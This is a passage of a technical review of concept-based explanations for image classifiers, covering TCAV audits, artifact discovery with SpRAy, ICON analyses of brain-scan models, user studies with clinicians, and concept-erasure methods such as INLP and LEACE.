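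Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure, because a few dozen images determine the explanation of every input, and because researchers share and reuse them. Suppose a hospital audits a vendor's melanoma network using photographs of rulers that the vendor supplied. The vendor wants a low score for "ruler" and could get one without changing the network. Choosing different unaltered photographs might be enough, given how far the vectors in the scene network moved between two collections that nobody had tampered with. An auditor should therefore collect the examples herself, or at least repeat the analysis with examples the vendor has never seen. The weakness was still a concern in August 2026, when Rane and colleagues listed sensitivity to the concept examples, to the auditing dataset and to deliberate changes in the inputs among the reasons for developing ICON.

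### Checks before trusting a CAV

The easiest check is whether the vector detects its concept in new images, including some from a source that supplied none of the examples. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 examples per concept, based on how accuracy changed as the number of examples grew. Nicolson and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 90% for their tests on Elements and ImageNet. A vector that fails doesn't represent the concept well enough for its TCAV score to mean much.

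Next, the user should learn the vector from two sources of example images and compare both the directions and the TCAV scores. To know what counts as a low similarity, she can split one source in half and learn a vector from each half. If the vectors from the two halves have a similarity of 0.8 and those from the two sources have a similarity of 0.1, the direction depends on the source. If the vectors from the halves also have a similarity of 0.1, she has too few examples to tell. Repeating the analysis with new random images doesn't replace this check, because the variance that Wenkmann and Garreau calculated comes only from the random images.

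With the same images, she can also replace the counterexamples and compute similarities with related and opposite concepts. A high similarity between opposites is a warning. She can repeat the test in several layers, leaving out any layer after which the network is purely linear, because the gradient there is the same for every image and the TCAV score of a single vector can only be 0 or 1. In a convolutional network, the spatial norms show whether the vector depends on position.

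The tests so far check the vector, but users can still draw the wrong conclusion about the network from a good vector if a tiny push along it has a different effect from the real concept. They should therefore change the concept in the images where possible, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag. If a push along the ruler CAV raises the melanoma output but pasting a ruler into photographs usually lowers it, they shouldn't report the TCAV score as evidence that the network treats rulers as a sign of melanoma.

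## Audits of models trained on real data

Changing a concept in the images is the most direct test of an explanation, but the first TCAV audits of networks trained on real data did not do this. In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers. They tested colours, textures, objects, sex and race, none of which is a class of these networks. Many results were expected, such as high scores for red in "fire engine" and stripes in "zebra", but others pointed to possible biases.

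### Race, sex and arms in ImageNet classifiers

The concept for one race got a high TCAV score for the class "ping-pong ball", and the signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output. The concept "female" got a high score for "apron", and "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested.

All these results passed the significance test, which was the only check on the "apron" result. Two others also agreed with earlier work. A 2017 study had already linked ping-pong balls with a particular race. In 2015, researchers had generated a picture of what a network classifies as a dumbbell, and it included an arm holding the weight.

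The generated picture is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the photographs used to compute the CAV. It suggests that arms are part of how a network represents dumbbells, but it doesn't show how much the prediction depends on them. An auditor could test that by comparing the network's predictions for photographs of the same dumbbell in a hand and on the floor. For "apron", the auditor would need photographs of women and men wearing the same apron.

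Without such photographs, the vector for "female" may stand for something else. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, which they connect with CEOs' suits. The vector for "female" might similarly respond to clothes or kitchens. The later finding that two image collections give nearly unrelated vectors for the same concept strengthens this worry. The scores justify investigating race and sex in these classes, but they don't confirm that the networks rely on either.

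### A sign of moderate eye disease in mild cases

Kim and colleagues also audited a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the retina on a five-level scale, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

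The results for level 1, mild disease, matched medical practice less well. Microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did a type of aneurysm (labelled HMA) that doctors associate with a higher level and that is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for level 1.

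The grading errors come from the network's actual predictions, so they are evidence beyond the TCAV score, but they don't show that HMA caused the errors. A high score for level 1 means that a push towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which by itself favours the correct grade. The push causes over-grading only if it raises the level 2 logit more. Suppose it raises the level 1 logit by 0.2 and the level 2 logit by 0.5, so that level 2 gains 0.3 on level 1. Removing only the effect on level 1 would increase this gain to 0.5 and make over-grading more likely. To find the right correction, the researchers would have to compare the sizes of both effects, which the TCAV score doesn't measure.

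### Finding artifacts that nobody has named

The doctor could recognise HMA as a problem because it was on the list of concepts. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, looks for artifacts without such a list. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended it to handle all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

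SpRAy first computes an explanation map for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output score among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. SpRAy then links each map to the maps most similar to it. Spectral clustering uses these links to give each image a few coordinates, so that images with many links between them end up close together. A person then decides what the images in each cluster have in common.

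For example, suppose 950 maps of horse photographs highlight the horse, which is in a different place each time, and 50 highlight a photographer's name in the bottom left corner. The 50 maps closely resemble one another, so they form a cluster. Earlier users of SpRAy found that a watermark of this kind influenced a network's recognition of horses.

Inspecting the clusters of 1,000 classes is laborious, so Anders and colleagues ranked the classes by how far apart their clusters lie compared with the spread inside each cluster. They checked the ranking against their own judgement of whether a class contained an artifact. The ranking agreed well with their judgement among the 20 highest-ranked classes, but it was little better than chance among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-ranked ones. Some of the lowest-ranked classes also contained artifacts.

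A class in which SpRAy finds no suspicious clusters may still have a shortcut. In a test with handwritten digits, researchers trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. SpRAy clearly separated coloured from plain images for six of the digits. It gave no warning for the digit 8, although the network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8.

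### Artifacts in ImageNet and in skin photographs

Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to ImageNet and found watermarks, image borders and objects that often appear alongside the class. To test whether these artifacts affect predictions, they pasted some into every test image and measured accuracy over 100 classes.

| Class | Artifact | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of puzzle pieces over the picture | Very large |
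| Carton | Chinese characters in the centre | Clear |
| Stole (a kind of scarf) | Head of a mannequin | Small |
| Stole | Rounded image corners | Hardly any |
| Carton | Watermark at the bottom right | Hardly any |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Hardly any |

The watermark on garbage trucks formed a distinct cluster of explanation maps, which highlighted it strongly, but pasting it into other pictures barely changed the model's predictions. A cluster of maps is therefore only weak evidence that an artifact has a large effect. The other watermark appears in many classes, so it does little to identify any one of them. Anders and colleagues also suspect that cropping often removed it during training.

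The jigsaw pattern is the best-confirmed artifact in the table, but it covers the whole picture and may also hide the object underneath. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on images with the pattern in every class, it reached about 50% accuracy, so the objects were still at least partly recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with the hospital tag. A similar count for "jigsaw puzzle" would separate errors caused by the network associating the pattern with that class from errors caused by the pattern hiding the object.

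Some artifacts are hard to paste into other images, such as the men's upper bodies that SpRAy found in photographs of swimming trunks. For these, the researchers learned a CAV and added it to the activations of other images. Adding the vector for "mannequin head" in one layer lowered the average logit of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the logit for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where the largest logit is 1. This confirms that the vector contains something the network associates with stoles, but that could be the mannequin's head or the stole itself, since the explanation maps for this layer highlighted both. The rounded corners are an even clearer case of confounding, because every image with them showed the same person in the same blue stole.

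Anders and colleagues also examined a skin-lesion network with 82% accuracy, trained on ISIC 2019. Other researchers already knew that colourful band-aids appear only beside harmless moles in this dataset. Adding the band-aid vector in a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. A network that made this association could overlook a melanoma with a band-aid beside it.

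The evidence confirms that the network responds to a large artificial push along the band-aid vector, but a real band-aid may move the activations less. In the 2025 comparison of filters and patterns, real band-aids barely reduced the accuracy of uncorrected networks. That comparison used different networks, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but the artificial push may exaggerate the danger of real band-aids.

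### Rulers, hair and pacemakers in medical models

SpRAy compares images, but an auditor can also compare neurons. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) did both with networks for skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Both comparisons can be described using a table with one row per image and one column per neuron, where each entry is the neuron's relevance to the prediction for that image. SpRAy groups similar rows, while the neuron comparison groups similar columns, which puts neurons together if they are relevant for the same images. A person then looks at the images for which each unusual group of neurons is most relevant.

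Clustering the pixel maps of a melanoma network revealed a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, that always lies in the same place. Rulers vary in position, so they did not form a cluster until the researchers clustered relevance in a later layer, where the network's representation of objects depends less on position. Comparing neurons also revealed groups that responded to rulers, band-aids, white hair and a bluish tint.

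No single search method found every artifact. The researchers had added timestamps to the endoscopy images and noise to the electrocardiograms, and these signals influenced the networks so strongly that they did not always stand out as unusual. A method that looks for a network's typical strategies can reveal these signals. An added change in brightness was hard to see among the neurons of the X-ray network but easy to find with SpRAy. The researchers could tell when a search had missed an artifact because they had added it themselves, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't, and so should try several methods.

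To confirm reliance on artifacts, Pahde and colleagues inserted them into test images of every class. Accuracy fell sharply when they inserted the planted circle, timestamp or brightness change, but these results don't cover the rulers, hair or bluish tint. The evidence for these natural artifacts is that certain neurons respond to them and contribute to the melanoma output, which is stronger than showing that a concept is decodable. But the garbage-truck watermark also had high relevance, so inserting the natural artifacts might still have only a small effect.

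The audit also helped correct labels. Pahde and colleagues trained a CAV for rulers and ranked the photographs by how strongly their activations pointed along it. The highest-ranked photographs without a ruler label contained rulers that annotators had missed, and the same method found unlabeled pacemakers in chest X-rays. Such omissions matter for later audits because a method that compares images with and without a ruler would put these photographs in the wrong group. Rane and colleagues, for instance, used Pahde's artifact labels to audit skin classifiers with ICON.

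### Does a brain scan reveal binge drinking?

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON, which divides a layer's variance among listed concepts, to two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They listed 30 concepts, including sex, income, blood pressure, cognitive test results and scanner settings. They added the outcome each network was supposed to predict, to stand for any genuine signal the other concepts missed.

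The first network had to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing it. Earlier work had predicted binge drinking from the brain scans of adolescents, and Rane and colleagues tested whether this also works in middle-aged and older people. The network reached 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, which suggests a weak but real sign of drinking in the brain.

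In the ICON analysis, sex explained more of the variance in the network's output than any other concept, and binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more once sex was accounted for. Linear probes also ranked sex highly, but they also assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction, so they did not show whether the network had learned anything beyond sex.

ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the strongest concept is unlikely to explain this result. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was only about 0.23, so the two share about 5% of their variance, and a strong sign of drinking would have had plenty of variance not shared with sex. The correlation also means that, with equally many drinkers and non-drinkers, a network using sex alone could reach an accuracy of at most 50% + 23%/2, or 61.5%, even if it identified sex perfectly. The network's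 accuracy of 60.0% is close to that limit.

As an independent check, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on about 6,000 people among whom sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two thirds of the original gain over guessing disappeared. A different network architecture trained on the original sample also depended mainly on sex, which suggests the shortcut comes from the data.

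The claim that the network relies on sex is well supported, because the retraining experiment doesn't depend on ICON's assumptions. However, that experiment compares two different networks. A more direct test would compare the original network's outputs within pairs of one drinker and one non-drinker of the same sex. If the network uses only sex, the drinker should get the higher output in about half of the pairs. The remaining 3.3 points may be meaningful, but with about 1,200 test participants the standard error is about 1.4 points, so they could reflect a faint sign of drinking, another shortcut or chance.

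### A brain-age model without an obvious shortcut

The second network estimates a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between estimated and actual age, can reveal diseases that make the brain age faster. The gap would be misleading if the estimate depended on the scanner or on a person's social circumstances.

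ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. Linear probes ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. To decide between the two methods, Rane and colleagues ran two further tests on the eight concepts that at least one method had ranked in the top five after age.

The first test compares the network's error in two groups of people with the same ages, one selected so that the concept has no correlation with age and one in which the usual correlation remains. If the network uses blood pressure as a proxy for age, for example, its error should be higher in the first group. The second test checks whether the network's estimate still depends on a concept after accounting for actual age and the other seven concepts. It predicts both the estimate and the concept from these variables, then checks whether the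 two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
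| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | Not testable | No |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, and the largest was only about 25 days. The second test found dependence on exactly the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, and on none of the three that only the probes had ranked highly. This supports ICON's ranking, although blood pressure only narrowly missed the threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a threshold of 0.00625.

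The first test also left out the top concept from each method. The youngest age group contained no retired people, for example, so the researchers could not break the link between employment status and age. Only the second test covers these two concepts.

The network is supposed to predict age, so it is no cause for concern that age explains 77% of the output's variance. Much of the useful information in the brain-age gap lies in the remaining variance, and about 22% of the total was unexplained. That unexplained part could come from disease, noise, a non-linear effect of a listed concept, or a shortcut that nobody listed. The audit makes a large effect of the eight tested concepts unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the brain-age gap measures brain health.

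### Who decides that a concept is spurious

An audit can show that a network uses sex to predict binge drinking, but not whether it should. Rane and colleagues call sex a shortcut because they were looking for a sign of drinking in the brain. A health service that only wanted to decide whom to offer advice could reasonably use sex as a predictor, though it wouldn't need a brain scan to learn a patient's sex. Age is the correct answer for the brain-age model, but it would also be a shortcut if the drinking classifier relied on it.

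In medicine, whether a concept is spurious often depends on when and why someone uses the model. Dermatologists draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, so a pen mark can be good evidence of melanoma in a hospital's archive. It is useless to a patient who wants to know whether to see a dermatologist. In the chest X-rays that Pahde and colleagues studied, pacemakers are more common among patients with an enlarged heart. A pacemaker may therefore help predict the condition, but a radiologist who wants the prediction to be based on the heart's size would reject it. HMA is a real sign of eye disease, and the doctor objected only to its importance for the mild grade.

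Statistics can't distinguish a legitimate sign from an artifact in these cases, since both may have the same correlation with the label. In photographs of swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of the class, and the men's upper bodies came third. Anders and colleagues had to use their own understanding of the classes to tell the difference, and even then they were not always sure. In a network that classifies faces as male or female, they found that visible ears counted as evidence for "male", but they left open whether this was a legitimate feature.

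Laypeople can judge concepts such as ears and swimming trunks, but medical concepts require a specialist. Pahde and colleagues warn that an unusual cluster may reflect a valid clinical sign that the network rarely needs, and recommend that model developers and medical experts inspect clusters together. For example, the bluish tint in the melanoma network may be an artifact of a camera or lamp. But a blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma, and a network could represent both with some of the same neurons. A dermatologist would have to look at the photographs to tell whether the lesion itself is blue or the colour comes from the camera or lighting.

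## Studies of people using concept explanations

A specialist can reject a spurious concept only after noticing it in an explanation. In the experiments and audits so far, the people reading the explanations were mostly researchers, who had often planted the artifact themselves. User studies give explanations to people without that advantage.

### Saliency maps of cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran such a study in 2018 with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They reused their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and two of their networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random ones. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps, rated how important the image and the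 caption were to the network, and stated how confident they were.

The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if their 300 judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the maps may not have helped them at all. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, they thought the network trained with correct captions relied mainly on the caption, although its accuracy on caption-free photographs indicated that it relied more on the image.

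The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against two kinds of saliency map but doesn't show that people do better with concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) nevertheless says that users given TCAV scores almost always identified the right concept. The original paper reports no such group, and the review gives no percentage or number of participants for it, so the claim shouldn't count as an experimental result.

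People would probably do well at this task with TCAV scores, because a worker who sees one bar for the image and one for the caption only has to pick the taller bar. But the researchers would already have done the difficult part by deciding that the caption was worth testing.

### Recommending a flawed dog classifier

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a study that came closer to an auditor's situation. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a network that recognises ten dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a planted artifact and others were normal. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible artifacts.

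Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The explanations were TCAV scores, saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations. Asterisks mark results the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
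|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, giving it a median rating of 2. Uninformed participants with TCAV scores gave it a 3, compared with 4 in the control condition. The difference is significant, but Adebayo and colleagues don't count it as a rejection, because 3 is the middle of the scale. A hospital that received such neutral recommendations might still deploy the network.

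The ratings of the normal network complicate this conclusion. With TCAV scores, the warning about possible artifacts lowered both networks' median ratings by one point, so the spurious network's median stayed one point below the normal one's. The warning may therefore have made people stricter without making them better at telling the networks apart. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though, because informed participants in the control condition still gave the spurious network a 4. Medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to show whether the gap stayed the same.

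A study could separate detection from general suspicion by reporting how often people reject each kind of network. Suppose a warning raises the rejection rate from 30% to 60% for spurious networks and from 10% to 40% for normal ones. People would reject twice as many spurious networks but also four times as many normal ones, and the difference between the two rates would still be 20 points.

TCAV's advantage among informed participants fits how the method works, since it scores only the concepts on its list. Someone who knows about a planted tag understands what a high score for it means. If the list covers only floppy ears, head shape and colour, the scores give even a careful reader little evidence that the model uses the tag.

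### Recognising the concepts in an explanation

Even when the right concept is on the list, people have to connect its name with what they see in an image. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 Mechanical Turk workers, who rated their machine learning experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

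Each worker judged ten photographs of scenes. Workers in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see, and a program used the ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes. All workers then guessed which class the network had predicted. The table gives the median time, and means and standard deviations for the other measures.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that workers recognised | Seconds per image | Accuracy in predicting the network's output |
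|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

Workers with longer lists of concepts took more time overall but less time per concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts present. An auditor who doesn't notice a ruler in the photograph can't connect it with the score for "ruler", however accurate the score is.

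The advantage of concepts over example images, 64.8% against 60.0%, is too small to rely on. The difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the four groups were about equal in size. Ramaswamy and colleagues also based the concept groups' figures on which class scored highest given the concepts each worker had ticked, not on the workers' own guesses.

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, applied to the correct concept labels, gave the network's actual output. A worker who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have had an accuracy of 100%, so the drop to about 64% in that calculation comes entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. Accuracy would probably be lower still with explanations that sometimes disagree with the network, as real ones do.

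The recommended limit of 32 concepts is based more on workers' preferences than on their performance, since recognition had already fallen with 16 concepts and accuracy barely changed. When workers could choose between explanations of different lengths and saw how often each matched the network, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. A short list is easier to use but more likely to omit the artifact. None of the explanations contained a planted artifact, so the study measured a skill people need to detect spurious concepts rather than detection itself.

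### Clinicians and concept explanations

Studies with medical experts have become much more common since 2023. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Most of the studies used heatmaps or similar explanations, and only six used concepts. The median number of clinicians per study was 10, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

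Clinicians generally liked concept explanations. In the largest study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals assessed explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans based on anatomical landmarks and image quality, and found them useful in 75% of cases. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations for prostate scans reported better understanding and trust, and graded the scans more accurately. In another prostate study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly because they often highlighted the wrong place. These were different experiments with few participants, so they are at most weak evidence that clinicians prefer concept explanations to heatmaps.

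A clinician can find an explanation useful and still accept an incorrect prediction. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts help clinicians judge when to trust a model, without the complacency that heatmaps can cause. For concepts, they cite the ultrasound study and a study with five gastroenterologists, but according to their own classification, neither assessed whether clinicians accepted incorrect predictions. Eleven of the 51 studies in the review considered this risk, but none of the five listed under TCAV or concept bottleneck models did.

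The closest evidence is less encouraging. Six clinicians saw explanations that combined scores for named attributes with prototypes, which are typical examples that the model compares with the image. The explanations made them more confident in the model's predictions, both correct and incorrect. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. The researchers designed the explanations in this experiment by hand, so it shows how experts respond to the format, not how well any method explains a network.

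*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Recognising a model's bias is closer to detecting a spurious concept than rating usefulness is, and the sample is much larger than usual. But the drop in accuracy combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

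### Correcting an error without finding its cause

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), however, argues that explanations can improve decisions even though they may not reliably reveal spurious correlations. It cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with saliency maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule incorrect ones.

Both claims can be true. Suppose a melanoma network calls a harmless mole malignant because a ruler lies beside it. A dermatologist may look again at the region the network highlighted and overrule the prediction. The patient benefits, but if the dermatologist never realises that the ruler caused the error, the network may make the same mistake the next time a harmless mole is photographed beside a ruler. Someone deciding whether to deploy or repair the network needs to know what causes its errors, even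 if dermatologists have been correcting them.

Dermatologists also can't be relied on to catch every error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

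The radiologists saw no concept explanations, so the experiment can't show whether these would have helped. It does show that a wrong suggestion can strongly influence even experienced radiologists, and an explanation would have to counteract that influence. Experience also seems to matter when people are given explanations. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues gave several kinds of explanation to laypeople and primary care physicians who were making skin diagnoses. The laypeople became more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

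### From dog breeds to medical diagnoses

Of the 200 participants in the dog-breed study, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about half had trained a model. The group was a reasonable stand-in for engineers who check a network before deployment, but not for the physicians who will use it.

Anyone can see that a tag pasted onto a photograph is irrelevant to a dog's breed. If uninformed participants failed to reject the network, they probably didn't notice that it relied on the tag, and expertise in dogs would hardly have helped. Expertise probably wouldn't help a dermatologist who sees scores only for borders and colours either, because her training can't supply the missing score for "ruler".

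The study provides much less evidence about how experts would judge a concept once they notice it. A dermatologist would recognise at once that a ruler is not a symptom, whereas a layperson might assume that doctors have a reason for using one. But because she knows that physicians tend to measure lesions that worry them, the dermatologist might also accept "ruler" as a sign of danger, even though the network should assess the lesion itself. The study didn't test this kind of judgement because it used artifacts on dog photographs.

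Ramaswamy and colleagues expect their results on recognising concepts to hold regardless of people's experience with machine learning. That is plausible for household objects such as toilets and sofas, but medical experience could matter more for medical concepts. A radiologist would recognise many signs that a layperson can't, though specialists may disagree about subtle ones. The times also don't transfer directly to clinicians. At 46.2 seconds per image, going through 32 concepts for 100 images would take 77 minutes, but a clinician wouldn't have to tick every concept. Ud Din and colleagues recommend that future studies measure decision time as well as accuracy, instead of relying on what clinicians report.

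*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Gaube and colleagues that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it. So people who give a low recommendation rating on a questionnaire, like the informed participants with TCAV scores who gave a 2, might still follow the network's predictions at work.

A more direct test would give dermatologists two networks with similar accuracy, only one of which relies on rulers, without telling them what might be wrong. Some would see concept scores that include "ruler" among many legitimate signs, some would see scores without it, and some would see only predictions. The researchers could record which network each dermatologist rejects, what reason she gives, how long she takes and whether she follows wrong predictions on new patients. The reasons would matter as much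 as the rejections, since someone who rejects the network that relies on rulers because of its score for "irregular border" hasn't noticed the problem.

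## Removing a concept from an ordinary classifier

Suppose a dermatologist rejects a melanoma network because it relies on rulers. An engineer could fix the network by deleting the ruler concept from its activations, changing the training objective so that the output stops responding to rulers, or changing the training data so that rulers no longer predict melanoma. Deletion takes the least computation because it can work without retraining, but it can remove information the network needs.

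### Projecting out a direction

The simplest deletion takes a CAV v of length 1 and subtracts each activation vector's component along it:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

Every image now has the value zero along v, so a linear classifier with the weights v can no longer detect the ruler. The projection also removes part of the task direction t, along which the network separates melanoma from moles, unless t is at right angles to v. If t has length 1 and its cosine with v is 0.6, the projection leaves t − 0.6v, whose length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Suppose the two classes lie one unit on either side of the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best possible accuracy then falls from 84% to 79%. With a cosine of 0.9, it falls to 67%. This loss occurs even if v is exactly the ruler's direction.

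Setting the component to zero can also produce activations unlike those of any real image. Anders and colleagues instead set it to the average of images without the artifact, a method they call projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC):

a′ = a − (a · v) v + (μ · v) v

Here μ is the average activation of the clean images. The method assumes that all other concepts are at right angles to v and that clean images hardly vary along v. If they do vary, P-ClArC erases those differences in every image, including images without a ruler.

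One projection may not be enough, because other directions can still carry the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weights, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until no new classifier does better than guessing. The weights from different rounds are at right angles to one another, so n rounds for a yes-or-no concept amount to multiplying the activations by a single matrix:

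P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

The goal is linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than by always guessing its most common value. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in 2020 on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using words that lean towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier at first separated the two groups perfectly, but after 35 rounds of projection its accuracy was 49.3%. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. Later layers could use this remaining information, so Ravfogel and colleagues apply the projection just before a classifier's last, linear layer and then retrain that layer. *Shielded Representations* (2023) goes further by using the gradients of a non-linear classifier to decide how to move each activation vector.

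Linear guarding also applies only to the dataset as a whole. A linear classifier may fail to predict sex across all professions but still predict it among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task.

### Fewer projections, less damage

INLP needs many rounds partly because it projects out classifier weights, which can point in a different direction from the concept. In the earlier two-activation example, a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, where c was the concept and n an unrelated property. Suppose n is something the task needs, such as the darkness of the lesion. The table shows what remains in the activations after each method, assuming c and n both average zero.

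| Method | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | n + c/2 | n + c/2 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Projecting out the average difference | 0 | n |
| LEACE | n | n |

INLP's first classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1), and projecting them out leaves half of the concept in each activation. The next classifier detects this remainder, and projecting out its weights also removes the lesion's darkness. The average difference in activations between images with and without the concept, which is also the pattern-based CAV, points along (1, 0), so projecting it out once is enough to remove the concept.

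*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The two methods were comparable at preventing a linear classifier from predicting the concept, and the single projection changed the similarities between unrelated words less. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from 2023, makes the smallest change that achieves linear guarding. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, summarise it as a search for the matrix P that minimises the average size of Pa − a while satisfying

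P cov(a, c) = 0

so that no activation has any covariance with the concept label after the change. For a single yes-or-no concept, write δ for cov(a, c) and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. The solution is then

a′ = a − δ [w · (a − μ)] / (w · δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is now the average over all images. LEACE uses the filter w to measure how much of the concept an image contains, and subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. In the example, w is (1, −1) and δ points along (1, 0), so LEACE measures exactly c and removes it from the first activation. But c and n were independent here, and rulers and malignancy are not.

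### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies the removal of a concept that is correlated with the task. It proves that a linear classifier trained to detect the concept can rely on task features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

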